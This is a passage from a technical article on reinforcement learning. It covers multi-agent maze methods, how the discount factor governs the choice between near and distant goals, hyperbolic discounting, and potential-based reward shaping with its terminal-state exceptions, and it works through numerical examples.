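Uwano and Takadama later introduced Directionality Reinforcement Learning (DRL), which they present as a complete method for cooperation without communication. It changes how an agent decides whether it can reach a goal first. The agent averages all the rewards it has received at that goal and compares the average with a threshold. With a reward of 10 and a threshold of 5, the goal value falls unless the agent has been first in more than half of its attempts, even if it was first in the latest one.

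DRL was tested in ten two-agent mazes and ten five-agent mazes, with 10 seeds each. The results table gives only the minimum number of steps over the seeds, which is the best run rather than a typical one. The difference is large for an unreliable method. A method that succeeds in one run out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

The five-agent results show the problem clearly when set beside the ones from the thesis:

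| Five-agent maze | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMRL, median run | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PMRL, best run | 9 | 9 | 15 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| DRL, best run | 9 | 9 | 15 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 16 |

DRL's best runs are identical to PMRL's in all ten mazes, so there is no sign here that the new threshold helped. Best runs cannot show whether DRL succeeded more often. The figures do show that DRL agents can sometimes find a solution where Profit Sharing agents found none, but they do not support Uwano and Takadama's suggestion that DRL can work efficiently for any number of agents.

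Uwano and Takadama write that, with two agents, DRL does better than Profit Sharing in all the mazes, but going by the minimum, it was better in two and equal in eight. They also acknowledge that DRL is weaker with larger groups, where they think it should put more weight on avoiding goals that an agent cannot reach first.

### When the maze changes

PMRL adapts slowly if a wall appears or a goal moves, because it never discards its shortest step counts and its goal values average over the agent's whole history. The Uwano thesis therefore includes a version called PMRL-OM (for "oblivion of memory"), which drops old step counts and gives recent episodes more weight. Uwano tested it in five kinds of maze that changed halfway through training. PMRL-OM found the shortest solution after every change, while PMRL often got stuck, particularly if the agents had to exchange goals. But agents that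 forgot too slowly kept following the old maze, and forgetting too quickly kept their goal values from settling.

Another version, PMRL-DRES, handles changes in the number of agents, the number of goals and the size of the rewards. Each agent ignores goals where its average reward is too low, as in DRL. When a third agent joined two trained ones, PMRL-DRES found the shortest solution in every run, while PMRL-OM found it in about 70% of runs. PMRL-DRES also adapted about 3,000 episodes sooner than agents that relearned from scratch, because it could reuse part of what it had learned.

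In a series of six mazes, PMRL-DRES matched or beat Profit Sharing in the first five. In the sixth, its median was six steps, compared with five for Profit Sharing, because some agents still followed directions they had learned in the previous maze.

More recent work from the group rewards actions as well as goals. In *Action-Based Intrinsic Reward Design for Cooperative Behavior Acquisition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Takeuchi and Takadama address a problem with EXPODE, an existing method that uses intrinsic rewards to improve exploration. Because those rewards do not target cooperation directly, agents may explore widely but seldom try the actions that cooperation requires. They therefore design intrinsic rewards for the actions themselves, which could help in tasks where cooperation involves more than sending each agent to a different place.

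### How far small mazes can take the evidence

A 3×8 maze has at most 24 cells, so with four actions per cell, the Q-table has at most 96 entries. A standard path-finding program could compute every distance almost instantly. Such a maze is therefore good for testing the threshold rule, because a researcher can calculate the correct answer and check whether the agents found it. Failures are also easier to trace, for example to an undiscovered route or a poor choice of goal.

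But learning is slow even in mazes this small. Uwano estimates that agents need 3,000 to 5,000 episodes to cover a 3×8 maze. In a much larger environment, they might never reach the distant goal by chance, and an internal reward at a goal has no effect until an agent gets there. It is also unclear from the maze results how well the method would work with a neural network instead of a table, since the network would have to estimate both Q-values and distances.

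Most of the experiments also let agents pass through each other, but Uwano made them collide in one test of PMRL-DRES. In a two-agent maze, the median run still reached the shortest solution, but the average fluctuated more than before. Uwano thinks that one agent sometimes blocked the other from a goal, which left the blocked agent with outdated step counts. Warehouse robots, one of Uwano's intended applications, would face this problem all the time.

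In the PMRL mazes, a move fails only if a wall or another agent blocks it, so these experiments don't show how large δ would have to be if moves could also fail at random.

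## How does the discount factor change the choice between near and distant goals?

The examples so far mostly kept γ at 0.9 and changed the reward at the distant goal. A designer can also keep the rewards fixed and change γ, provided the distant goal already has a larger reward than the near one.

### The critical discount factor

Let Δ be the number of extra steps to the chosen goal, t_g − t_o. The agent prefers the chosen goal if r_g·γ^Δ > r_o, which means

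γ > (r_o/r_g)^(1/Δ)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. Suppose the distant goal D gives a reward of 12 and the near goal N still gives 10. D is two steps farther from the start than N, so the critical value is √(10/12) ≈ 0.913. At γ = 0.9 the agent goes to N, and at γ = 0.95 it goes to D. If D were 20 steps farther away than N, γ would have to exceed 0.991 for the agent to choose D.

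| Reward at D (N pays 10) | 2 extra steps | 20 extra steps | 100 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.913 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.707 | 0.966 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.891 | 0.977 |

If both goals give a reward of 10, the critical value of γ is 1 at every distance, so no γ below 1 makes the agent prefer D. At γ = 1 the goals tie, but the agent also loses nothing by pacing for a thousand steps before it enters either one. To make the agent prefer D in the original corridor, the designer therefore has to change the rewards.

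That conclusion assumes one γ for the whole corridor. Some papers, such as *AdaGamma* (2026), let γ vary from state to state. If γ were 1 in the cells to the right of the start and 0.9 elsewhere, D would be worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 from the start and N only 8.1.

Raising γ doesn't always favour the longer route either. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 50 one step later and takes 50 away the step after that, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only if γ is between 0.28 and 0.72. If γ is lower, the agent goes left because it discounts the 50 too heavily. It also goes left if γ is higher, because the later loss then offsets too much of the gain. The critical discount factor is reliable only when each goal gives a single reward and ends the episode.

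### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the *effective horizon*. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, give another way to understand it. An agent that discounts by γ assigns the same values as one that doesn't discount but has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step. At γ = 0.9, such an agent would live for 10 steps on average. (*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the same term for a different quantity, which measures how hard a task is to learn.)

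Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight keeps shrinking with distance. At γ = 0.9, a reward 10 steps away counts for 35% of its size, and one 50 steps away for 0.5%. To prefer D, the agent may need a horizon longer than the extra distance to D, Δ. When Δ is large, the critical discount factor corresponds to a horizon of about Δ/ln(r_g/r_o). If D's reward is 20% larger than N's, the horizon has to be about 5.5 times the extra distance. A horizon equal to the extra distance is enough only if D's reward is at least about 2.7 times N's.

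Samiei and colleagues tested ten discount factors, with horizons from two steps to infinity, in three grid tasks. The best horizon for collecting 40 scattered items was 16 or 32 steps. The best horizons for reaching one large reward while avoiding lava were between 32 and 512 steps. The third task had small rewards scattered through four rooms and a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, and its best horizon was 128 steps. An infinite horizon, γ = 1, was not among the best settings in any of the tasks.

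### When a higher γ stops making a difference

In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that stays optimal for all values of γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is *Blackwell optimal*. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains, the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into a finite number of intervals, each with its own optimal policy. The corridor with 12 at D has four:

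| Discount factor | Cells from which the agent goes to N |
|---|---|
| Below 0.913 | −2, −1 and the start |
| 0.913 to 0.955 | −2 and −1 |
| 0.955 to 0.970 | −2 |
| Above 0.970 | None |

The Blackwell optimal policy is to go right from every cell. The last interval begins at 0.970, which is this corridor's *Blackwell discount factor*. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) introduced that term and proved that every finite task has one.

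When both goals give a reward of 10, the Blackwell optimal policy goes to the nearer one. Even at γ = 0.9999, an optimal policy therefore picks N over D every time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this result for tasks that give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In these tasks, a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful path.

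If γ is too low, the agent may choose a quick policy that succeeds less often. Suppose both goals give a reward of 10, but the near goal, N, does so on only 80% of visits, for an average of 8. If the distant goal is two steps farther away, the critical discount factor is √0.8 ≈ 0.894, and an agent with a lower γ goes to N even though it is less reliable.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) recommends setting γ at or above the Blackwell value, but not too close to 1 because computers work with finite precision. At γ = 0.9999, N is worth only 0.002 more than D from the start of the original corridor.

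### Raising γ or raising the reward

When the reward at D is 12, the designer can send the agent there by raising γ from 0.9 to 0.92 or by raising the reward to 12.5. Raising γ also increases the weight the agent gives to every other delayed reward.

Suppose a side passage leads to a third goal, E, which gives a reward of 15 and is eight steps from the start. If the designer raises the reward at D from 12 to 12.5 and keeps γ at 0.9, the three goals are worth 8.1 (N), 8.2 (D) and 7.17 (E), so the agent goes to D. If the designer keeps the reward at D at 12 and raises γ to 0.95, the values are 9.03, 9.77 and 10.48, so the agent goes to E. With that reward, the agent goes to D only if γ is between 0.913 and 0.928. If the reward at E were 16, no γ would lead the agent to D, because it would switch directly from N to E at γ = 0.910.

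Changing γ affects every choice that involves a delay, whereas changing a goal's reward affects only the comparisons that involve that goal. A lower γ also gives the agent a stronger incentive to hurry. If there is only one goal, a step in the wrong direction delays reaching it by two steps, which lowers the return by 19% at γ = 0.9 and by 2% at γ = 0.99. A designer who changes γ must also update it in any potential-based shaping term.

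One advantage of raising γ is that the designer doesn't need to know where the better goals are. An agent with a long horizon will favour any large enough distant reward it discovers, whereas a designer can only raise the reward at a goal they have already chosen.

### Why a high γ is hard to learn with

In theory, the data an agent needs grows quickly with the horizon. According to *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023), the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy grows in the worst case with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would require a thousand times as many samples. In some tasks where the agent can always return to earlier states, the number grows only with the square, so the same change would require a hundred times as many.

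Very low and very high discount factors both work poorly, partly because they shrink the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the alternative. If a single goal gives a reward of 10 and is 50 steps away, a step in the wrong direction reduces the discounted return by only 0.011 at γ = 0.9, because the goal has little value at that distance. The reduction is 0.12 at γ = 0.99, but only 0.019 at γ = 0.999, because delay barely lowers the goal's value. The gap is largest at γ = 0.98, where the effective horizon matches the distance to the goal.

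A low γ can also reduce the effect of an agent's estimation errors. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) studied methods that estimate a policy's values with updates like those of Q-learning. They proved that lowering γ has exactly the same effect as keeping it high and penalising the squares of the value estimates, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. The penalty shrinks large estimates, including those that come from a few lucky episodes. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related result for planning. Using γ = 0.9 in a task whose true γ is 0.99 gives the same policy as assuming that every step has a 9% chance of landing the agent in a random state, which would make long plans of little use.

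Amit and colleagues tested the effect of lowering the discount factor, γ, on 1,000 random 4×4 grids, where they judged the value estimates at γ = 0.99. With little data, agents that learned with a lower γ had smaller errors. The researchers also trained simulated robots for up to 200,000 steps and scored them on undiscounted reward. With the full 200,000 steps, a γ of around 0.99 worked best. With less data, lower values generally did better, and the four-legged robot Ant did best at γ = 0.8. Lowering γ helped less when the data covered the states unevenly.

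These robots earn reward continuously for moving forward, so a short horizon does little harm to their performance. With γ = 0.8, an agent that earns nothing until it reaches a goal would prefer one 20 steps farther away only if its reward were more than about 87 times as large as the near goal's. The designer would have to add guidance along the way to the distant goal.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested agents that learn from a fixed dataset, with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many of them still levelled off far below the best possible performance, and shortening the horizon helped considerably. But shortening the horizon can also discard information the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs tasks in which an agent that learns only from short segments of experience cannot work out which policy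 is right.

Training on distant goals can even make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) varied the distance of the training goals, then had a perfect planner give every agent a series of nearby goals. Agents that imitated recorded actions did much worse if they had trained on distant goals, and reinforcement learning agents did somewhat worse. The researchers argue that because many different first steps can lead to the same distant goal, the goal gives an agent little information about what to do now, so the agent learns to rely less on goals in general.

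Language models are an exception to the usual preference for γ below 1. Their episodes have a maximum length, so returns stay finite without discounting, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. In *ProCredit* (2026), γ is 0.95, so each turn the model adds cuts the credit for earlier turns by 5%. Models trained this way used fewer turns but lost accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks. However, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* reports much shorter answers to maths problems with no loss of accuracy. It discounts only the reasoning, and aims for a γ close enough to 1 that the model never gains by trading accuracy for brevity. Both results fit the theory of Blackwell optimality, although the critical value of γ for a real language task is hard to know in advance.

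### A cost for every step

An agent can also prefer nearer goals because each step costs something. Suppose γ is 1 and every step that does not enter a goal costs c. The walk to the distant goal includes Δ more of these steps, so the agent prefers it if

r_g > r_o + cΔ

With c = 1, D's reward has to be more than 12. The threshold rises linearly with distance rather than exponentially. A goal 50 steps farther than N would need a reward of more than 60, compared with more than 1,940 for an agent with γ = 0.9 and no step penalty.

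If the designer multiplies both goal rewards by 10, a discounting agent makes the same choice, but an agent with a step cost will walk farther for the larger reward. The difference between the rewards is now 10 times as large, while the penalty for each step is unchanged.

For short distances and a γ near 1, discounting and a step penalty are nearly interchangeable. Discounting a reward of 10 at γ = 0.99 takes off about 0.1 per step, much like a step penalty of 0.1. If the agent has both, a step penalty of c affects its choice in the same way as adding c/(1 − γ) to the reward at each goal. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, this adds 10 to each reward. N's reward becomes 20, so D's would have to be 20/0.81 = 24.69. Subtracting the added 10 gives the threshold of 14.69 from the earlier example with a step penalty.

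### Changing preferences on the way

Suppose the agent starts ten steps before a fork. From the fork, the near goal N is three steps away and gives a reward of 10, while the distant goal D is eight steps away and gives a reward of 15. Walking to the fork brings both goals ten steps closer.

As the agent approaches the fork, ordinary (exponential) discounting multiplies both values by the same factor, so their order can't change. The critical discount factor stays at 0.922 all the way to the fork. An agent with γ = 0.95 therefore prefers the distant goal, D, throughout, while one with γ = 0.9 prefers the near goal, N.

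Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward r at distance d is worth r/(1 + d), or more generally r/(1 + kd), where k sets how steep the discounting is. With k = 1, the agent changes its mind:

| | N (pays 10) | D (pays 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/14 = 0.71 | 15/19 = 0.79 |
| At the fork | 10/4 = 2.5 | 15/9 = 1.67 |

The extra five steps to D matter little when both goals are far away, but a lot when N is close. The agent switches its preference from D to N once N is fewer than nine steps away. A reward of 13.6 at D is enough to make the agent prefer D at the start, but the designer would have to set it above 22.5 for the agent to still prefer D at the fork. For an exponential agent with γ = 0.9, the threshold is 16.9 at both points.

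People often prefer a smaller, earlier reward to a larger, later one, but switch when both are delayed equally. Fedus and colleagues give the example of someone who would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose the $1.1 million if the two dates were 365 and 366 days away. This need not be irrational. Discounting should be exponential if it reflects a known, constant risk of losing the reward, but uncertainty about the size of that risk can make it hyperbolic.

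Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, distinguish three ways an agent can deal with them. A *resolute* agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start, so it goes to D. A *naïve* agent replans at every step without expecting its preferences to change, so it sets out for D and ends up at N. A *sophisticated* agent predicts that it would turn off at the fork and plans accordingly. Here it also ends up at N, but it might take another route to D if there were one that avoided the fork. With exponential discounting, all three agents behave the same way.

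In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), a naïve agent doesn't foresee that it will want to stop at a doughnut shop once it gets close. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) notes that naïve agents sometimes give up partway to a goal, while sophisticated agents don't start unless they will finish. A sophisticated agent therefore avoids abandoned trips, but it may not go to the distant goal at all.

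Fedus and colleagues built a hyperbolic agent from ordinary Q-learning. It learns Q-values for many discount factors at once and takes a weighted average, because the right mixture of exponential curves adds up to a hyperbolic one. They tested it in a task where the agent chose between paths, and longer paths gave more reward but carried a greater risk of death. When the risk varied unpredictably between episodes, the hyperbolic agent estimated the value of each path far more accurately than agents with a single γ. However, the agent chose only once, at the start, so it could not reverse its choice later.

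The agent also beat a strong baseline in 14 of 19 Atari games, but a version that learned with many discount factors and acted on only one did nearly as well. Most of the benefit apparently came from the extra learning rather than from acting hyperbolically.

The agent is naïve in Skalse and Abate's sense, because it restarts the hyperbolic curve at every step. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) correct this in *Decoupling Time and Risk* by measuring delays from the start of the episode. Their agent has taken ten steps when it reaches the fork, so it still divides the rewards by 14 and 19 and continues to D. It beat the naïve version in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. Both agents discounted hyperbolically, so this comparison is evidence for keeping to a plan rather than for hyperbolic discounting itself.

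The simplest way to keep an agent on course for a distant goal is to use a single γ for the whole episode. Averaging Q-values over several discount factors can bring reversals back. For example, an agent that gives equal weight to its Q-values for γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.95 values N at 3.05 and D at 3.30 at the start of the walk to the fork. At the fork, it values N at 7.71 and D at 6.81, so it switches to N, even though neither discount factor would cause a reversal on its own.

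## When does an added reward leave the choice of goal unchanged?

Raising the reward at D sends the agent to D. A designer who only wants the agent to learn faster needs the opposite kind of change, one that gives it hints along the way without altering which goal is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a shaping reward that does this in every environment. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and adds to every step

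F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Ng and colleagues proved that the shaped task then has the same optimal policies as the original, which they called policy invariance. They also proved that no other added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Let the potential of each cell in the corridor be minus its distance to D. The start has a potential of −5, the cell to its right −4 and the cell to its left −6. Give both goals a potential of 0 for now, even though N is eight steps from D. At γ = 0.9, a step right from the start adds 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, and a step left adds 0.9 × (−6) + 5 = −0.4. The two direct routes add up like this:

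| Route | Shaping reward on each step | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Left to N | −0.4, −0.3, 7 | 5 |
| Right to D | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 5 |

Walking left loses a little reward at first, but the step into N makes up for all of it. Both routes gain exactly 5, so N is now worth 13.1 and D 11.56, and N still leads by 1.54.

To see why this always happens, write out the discounted shaping rewards for an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

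[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Entering s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount. Every potential cancels in this way except the ones at the two ends. If the original return is U and the episode lasts T steps,

shaped return = U + γ^T·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent cannot change its first state, so −Φ(first state) is the same for every policy. The other term is zero if the last state has a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, that term approaches zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

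The same argument works from any state onwards, whatever action the agent takes there, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the Q-value in the shaped task. The correction depends on the state but not on the action, so the best action stays the best. In slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adds that the equation holds for every policy and not just the optimal ones. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return in the shaped task therefore falls 0.1 short in the original as well. The action gaps do not change either, so a larger potential cannot give the agent a safer margin between its final Q-values.

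The guarantee also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, as *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) points out for agents that navigate a grid with a limited view. It holds because the potentials cancel along every path, however the agent chose it.

An agent can earn shaping rewards by walking in a loop, but this doesn't raise its total. Stepping right from the start and back again earns 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The agent is then back at the start two steps late, so the 5 it can still collect is worth only 4.05, and the total is 5, the same as without the loop. Bahrpeyma corrects a common misstatement by pointing out that a loop can earn something, even on every step, but that no policy can use it to increase its shaped return relative to other policies.

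### Why no other form is safe everywhere

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives a counterexample modelled on the original proof. It has three states. From the first, the agent can go straight to the last, where the episode ends, or make a detour through the middle one. Let Δ be the discounted shaping reward for the detour minus the shaping reward for the direct step.

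If F comes from a potential that is zero in the last state, both routes earn minus the potential of the first state from F, so Δ is zero. If Δ is instead 2, an external reward of 1 on the direct step, with none elsewhere, makes the direct route better by 1 in the original task. Adding F then makes the detour better by 1. If Δ is −2, an external reward of −1 on the direct step makes the detour better by 1 in the original task, and adding F makes the direct route better by 1. For any nonzero Δ, an external reward of Δ/2 on the direct step creates a task in which F reverses the choice.

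This environment is constructed specifically for F, so the theorem does not imply that every other shaping reward does harm in every task. An extra reward of 1 at D is not potential-based shaping with zero potentials at the goals. From the start, the agent still goes to N, because D is worth only 11 × 0.9⁴ = 7.22. The bonus still changes the set of optimal policies, because it breaks the tie in the cell to the right of the start.

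The original proof requires F to be safe even if any state might follow any other, but the designer of a maze knows that the agent cannot jump across it. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that potential-based shaping is still the only safe form when the designer knows which moves are impossible but not how likely the others are. This holds provided that, wherever a state has several possible successors, the environment might let the agent choose between them by its actions.

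Jenner and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require finding Φ. If two two-step routes start in the same state and end in the same state, a potential-based reward must give both the same discounted sum. A bonus of 1 for every step to the right fails the test, because going right and then left earns 1, while going left and then right earns 0.9. With the distance-based potential, both routes earn 0.95. Passing the test proves that the reward is potential-based only if, for any two moves out of the same state, the agent can reach a common state with one more step after each.

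### A potential works like a starting value

If both goals have a potential of zero, then no choice of potentials for the other cells can make D the best goal in the original corridor, because it wasn't the best goal before shaping. If the designer gave the cell beside D a potential of 1,000, the agent would receive a large reward for reaching that cell, but it would lose the same amount, after discounting, when it moved on.

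Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains the result by comparing two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives no shaping rewards, but each entry in its table starts at the potential of its state, so both entries for the corridor's start begin at −5.

Now both agents step right from the start, with a learning rate of 0.1. The shaped agent's entry goes from 0 to 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14. The other agent's entry goes from −5 to −5 + 0.1 × (0.9 × (−4) + 5) = −4.86, so it also rises by 0.14. Wiewiora proves by induction that the updates stay identical as long as the agents have the same experiences, so their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any selection rule that depends only on the differences between actions' Q-values, such as ε-greedy or Boltzmann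 selection, therefore produces the same behavior in both agents.

This makes policy invariance less surprising, because Q-learning converges on the true Q-values from any starting table. A poor initial guess slows learning but doesn't change the final values. Wiewiora concludes that anyone who uses a table might as well fill it with the potentials instead of changing the rewards. The proof extends to related methods that learn from one step to the next, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks, where one update can change the values of many states.

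### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential. A designer may want to revise it as the agent learns, for instance because a better estimate of the distances has become available. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the shaping reward uses each potential as it stood when the agent arrived in the state:

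F = γΦ(next state, time of arrival there) − Φ(current state, time of arrival here)

Suppose the agent enters the cell to the right of the start while its potential is −4, and the designer then changes the potential to −2. Entering the cell added 0.9 × (−4), so leaving must subtract −4 for the two amounts to cancel after discounting. If the program subtracts the new value, −2, instead, the route to D loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 of return.

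The potentials never have to stop changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose best route takes 41 steps, with a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 at the goal. Each time the agent entered a state, that state received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potential was between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which on average encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Agents in both versions still learned the 41-step route. They took longer than agents without shaping, which was to be expected because random potentials contain no useful information.

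Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold under this extension, because no starting table can reflect later changes in the potential. Most agents with neural networks also store old experiences and learn from them again. Bahrpeyma points out that the proof fails for these agents if the program keeps the old potential for the state the agent left but looks up a new one for the state it entered. Recomputing both from the current potential is valid shaping at that moment, but the agent then learns from a series of slightly different tasks, and the theorem does not guarantee how well it will learn from them.

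Bahrpeyma adds that if the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, the result applies to the agent and environment as one combined system. The original task's optimal policies may therefore not remain optimal.

### Why goals need a potential of zero

The example above gave N a potential of 0. A program that computed every potential from the distance to D would have given N a potential of −8, and the step into N would then have added 0.9 × (−8) + 7 = −0.2 instead of 7. The last term in the shaped return, 0.9³ × (−8) = −5.83, would not cancel, because the agent never leaves N.

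This lowers N's return from 8.1 to 2.27, not counting the 5 that the starting state's potential adds to both routes. D's potential is already 0, so its return stays at 6.56, which is now the higher of the two. If the designer sets N's potential to 0 as well, N has the higher return again.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this exception and gave a starker example. From the same state, an agent can step into a goal that pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000, or into one that pays 100 and has a potential of 10. With a potential of 0 in the state before them, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The worthless goal wins if

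1,000γ > 100 + 10γ, so γ > 10/99 ≈ 0.101

Almost every discount factor in practical use is higher than that.

Earlier remedies were inadequate. According to Grześ, Ng and colleagues required that the agent receive no shaping reward for actions taken in a goal state. But the agent takes no actions there, so the goal can still have any potential. In a 2010 doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step, into the goal, but then the potential of the state before the goal doesn't cancel. In the corridor, the shaping rewards would add up to −0.67 on the way to N and 4.34 on the way to D. N would be worth 7.43 and D 10.90, so the agent would still choose D even if both goals had a potential of zero.

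The remedy in the 2017 paper is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The shaping reward for the last step then subtracts what the agent gained if the potentials rose along the route, or adds back what it lost if they fell. The reward of 7 for stepping into N adds back such a loss. A reward like this can look alarming, even though the totals are still correct. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* notes that if all potentials are negative or zero, and those of terminal states are zero, even a step into lava earns a shaping reward of zero or more.

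Wiewiora's comparison with starting values helps explain the exception. An agent corrects its initial guess for a state by acting there, but it never acts in a goal. If the guess for N is −8, it stays at −8, and the agent values every step into N at 10 + 0.9 × (−8) = 2.8.

Goals can share a nonzero potential if there is no discounting. Grześ shows this with a linear program whose variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state. All the potentials drop out except those of the goals, each multiplied by the chance of ending there. If every goal has the same potential, their contribution is constant. But with γ below 1, the same potential has a larger effect at a goal the agent reaches sooner. A potential of −12 at N and D also turns each reward of 10 into −0.8, so the agent does best by never reaching either goal.

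### Terminal potentials and the threshold reward

The exception also explains how potential-based shaping relates to the threshold rule. A potential at the goal adds γ^T·Φ(goal) to the return of an agent that arrives on step T. An extra reward of k at the goal adds γ^(T − 1)·k. The two are equal if

Φ(goal) = k/γ

Raising a goal's reward by k is therefore the same as giving it a terminal potential of k/γ. The extra reward of 5 that made the agent go right in the original corridor corresponds to a potential of 5.56 at D. The agent acts as if the reward at each goal were r + γΦ(goal), and the designer can use these effective rewards in the threshold formula. From the start, the agent chooses D if D's effective reward is more than N's effective reward divided by 0.81.

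| Potential at N | Potential at D | Effective reward at N | Effective reward at D | The agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | N |
| 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.25 | N |
| 0 | 5.56 | 10 | 15 | D |
| −2 | 0 | 8.2 | 10 | N |
| −8 | 0 | 2.8 | 10 | D |

If N has a potential of zero, D's potential must be above 2.61, which is 2.35 divided by 0.9. If D has a potential of zero, N's must be below −2.11.

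An internal reward like the one Uwano and colleagues used is thus a potential-based shaping reward designed to break the rule for terminal states. The potentials of the non-goal cells do not affect which goal the agent chooses. A designer can therefore use the goals' potentials to select a goal and the other potentials to guide the search.

A designer can do this by accident. A potential based on the distance to a favoured goal is zero at that goal and negative at every other goal. The mistake would look like a success if the designer wanted the agent to choose D. But if the designer only wanted to speed up learning, and N was the better goal, the agent would end up at the wrong goal for a reason that is easy to miss.

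### When time runs out

Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. If the agent's return also ends there, the last state is terminal for that episode, and its potential counts toward the return.

Suppose every ordinary cell in the corridor has a potential of 100 minus its distance to D, both goals have a potential of zero, and the program stops each episode after 20 steps. An agent that paces around and is next to D when the episode stops earns no external reward, but the leftover term gives it 0.9²⁰ × 99 = 12.04. Going to N would give it 8.1, so the agent does best by avoiding both goals.

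Grześ therefore sets the potential to zero at the cut-off as well. A cell keeps its normal potential when an episode passes through it and continues. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* explains that this makes the potential depend on time, since the same cell has one potential during an episode and another at the end. The method also works if episodes differ in length.

A designer can instead keep the potential and accept a small error. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* does this with a limit of 324 steps. Discounting over that many steps reduces the leftover term to at most about 4% of the largest potential, so the error grows with the size of the potentials. Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state lowers the return by c in an episode that reaches a terminal state, but by only c(1 − γ^T) in one that runs out of time after T steps. In the 20-step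 corridor, adding c = 100 raises the return for running out of time by 12.16 relative to the return for reaching a goal.

Whether to change the last state's potential when an episode is cut off depends on the update rule. Some programs stop the episode but still include the estimated value of the last state in the final update, as if the agent were going to continue. In that case the potential should stay as it is, because the estimated value already contains −Φ(last state), which cancels it.

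An ending can also occur inside the agent's planning. The R-max algorithm builds a model of its environment and assumes that any state it hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible value. Its plans stop at these unknown states, so Grześ treats them as terminal. The potentials of unknown states affect where R-max explores, but those of familiar states that aren't goals don't. Earlier work had required every potential to be at least as high as the true value of its state. Grześ shows that R-max remains optimistic as long as unknown states have potentials of zero or more and known goals have potentials of zero.

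### Several agents

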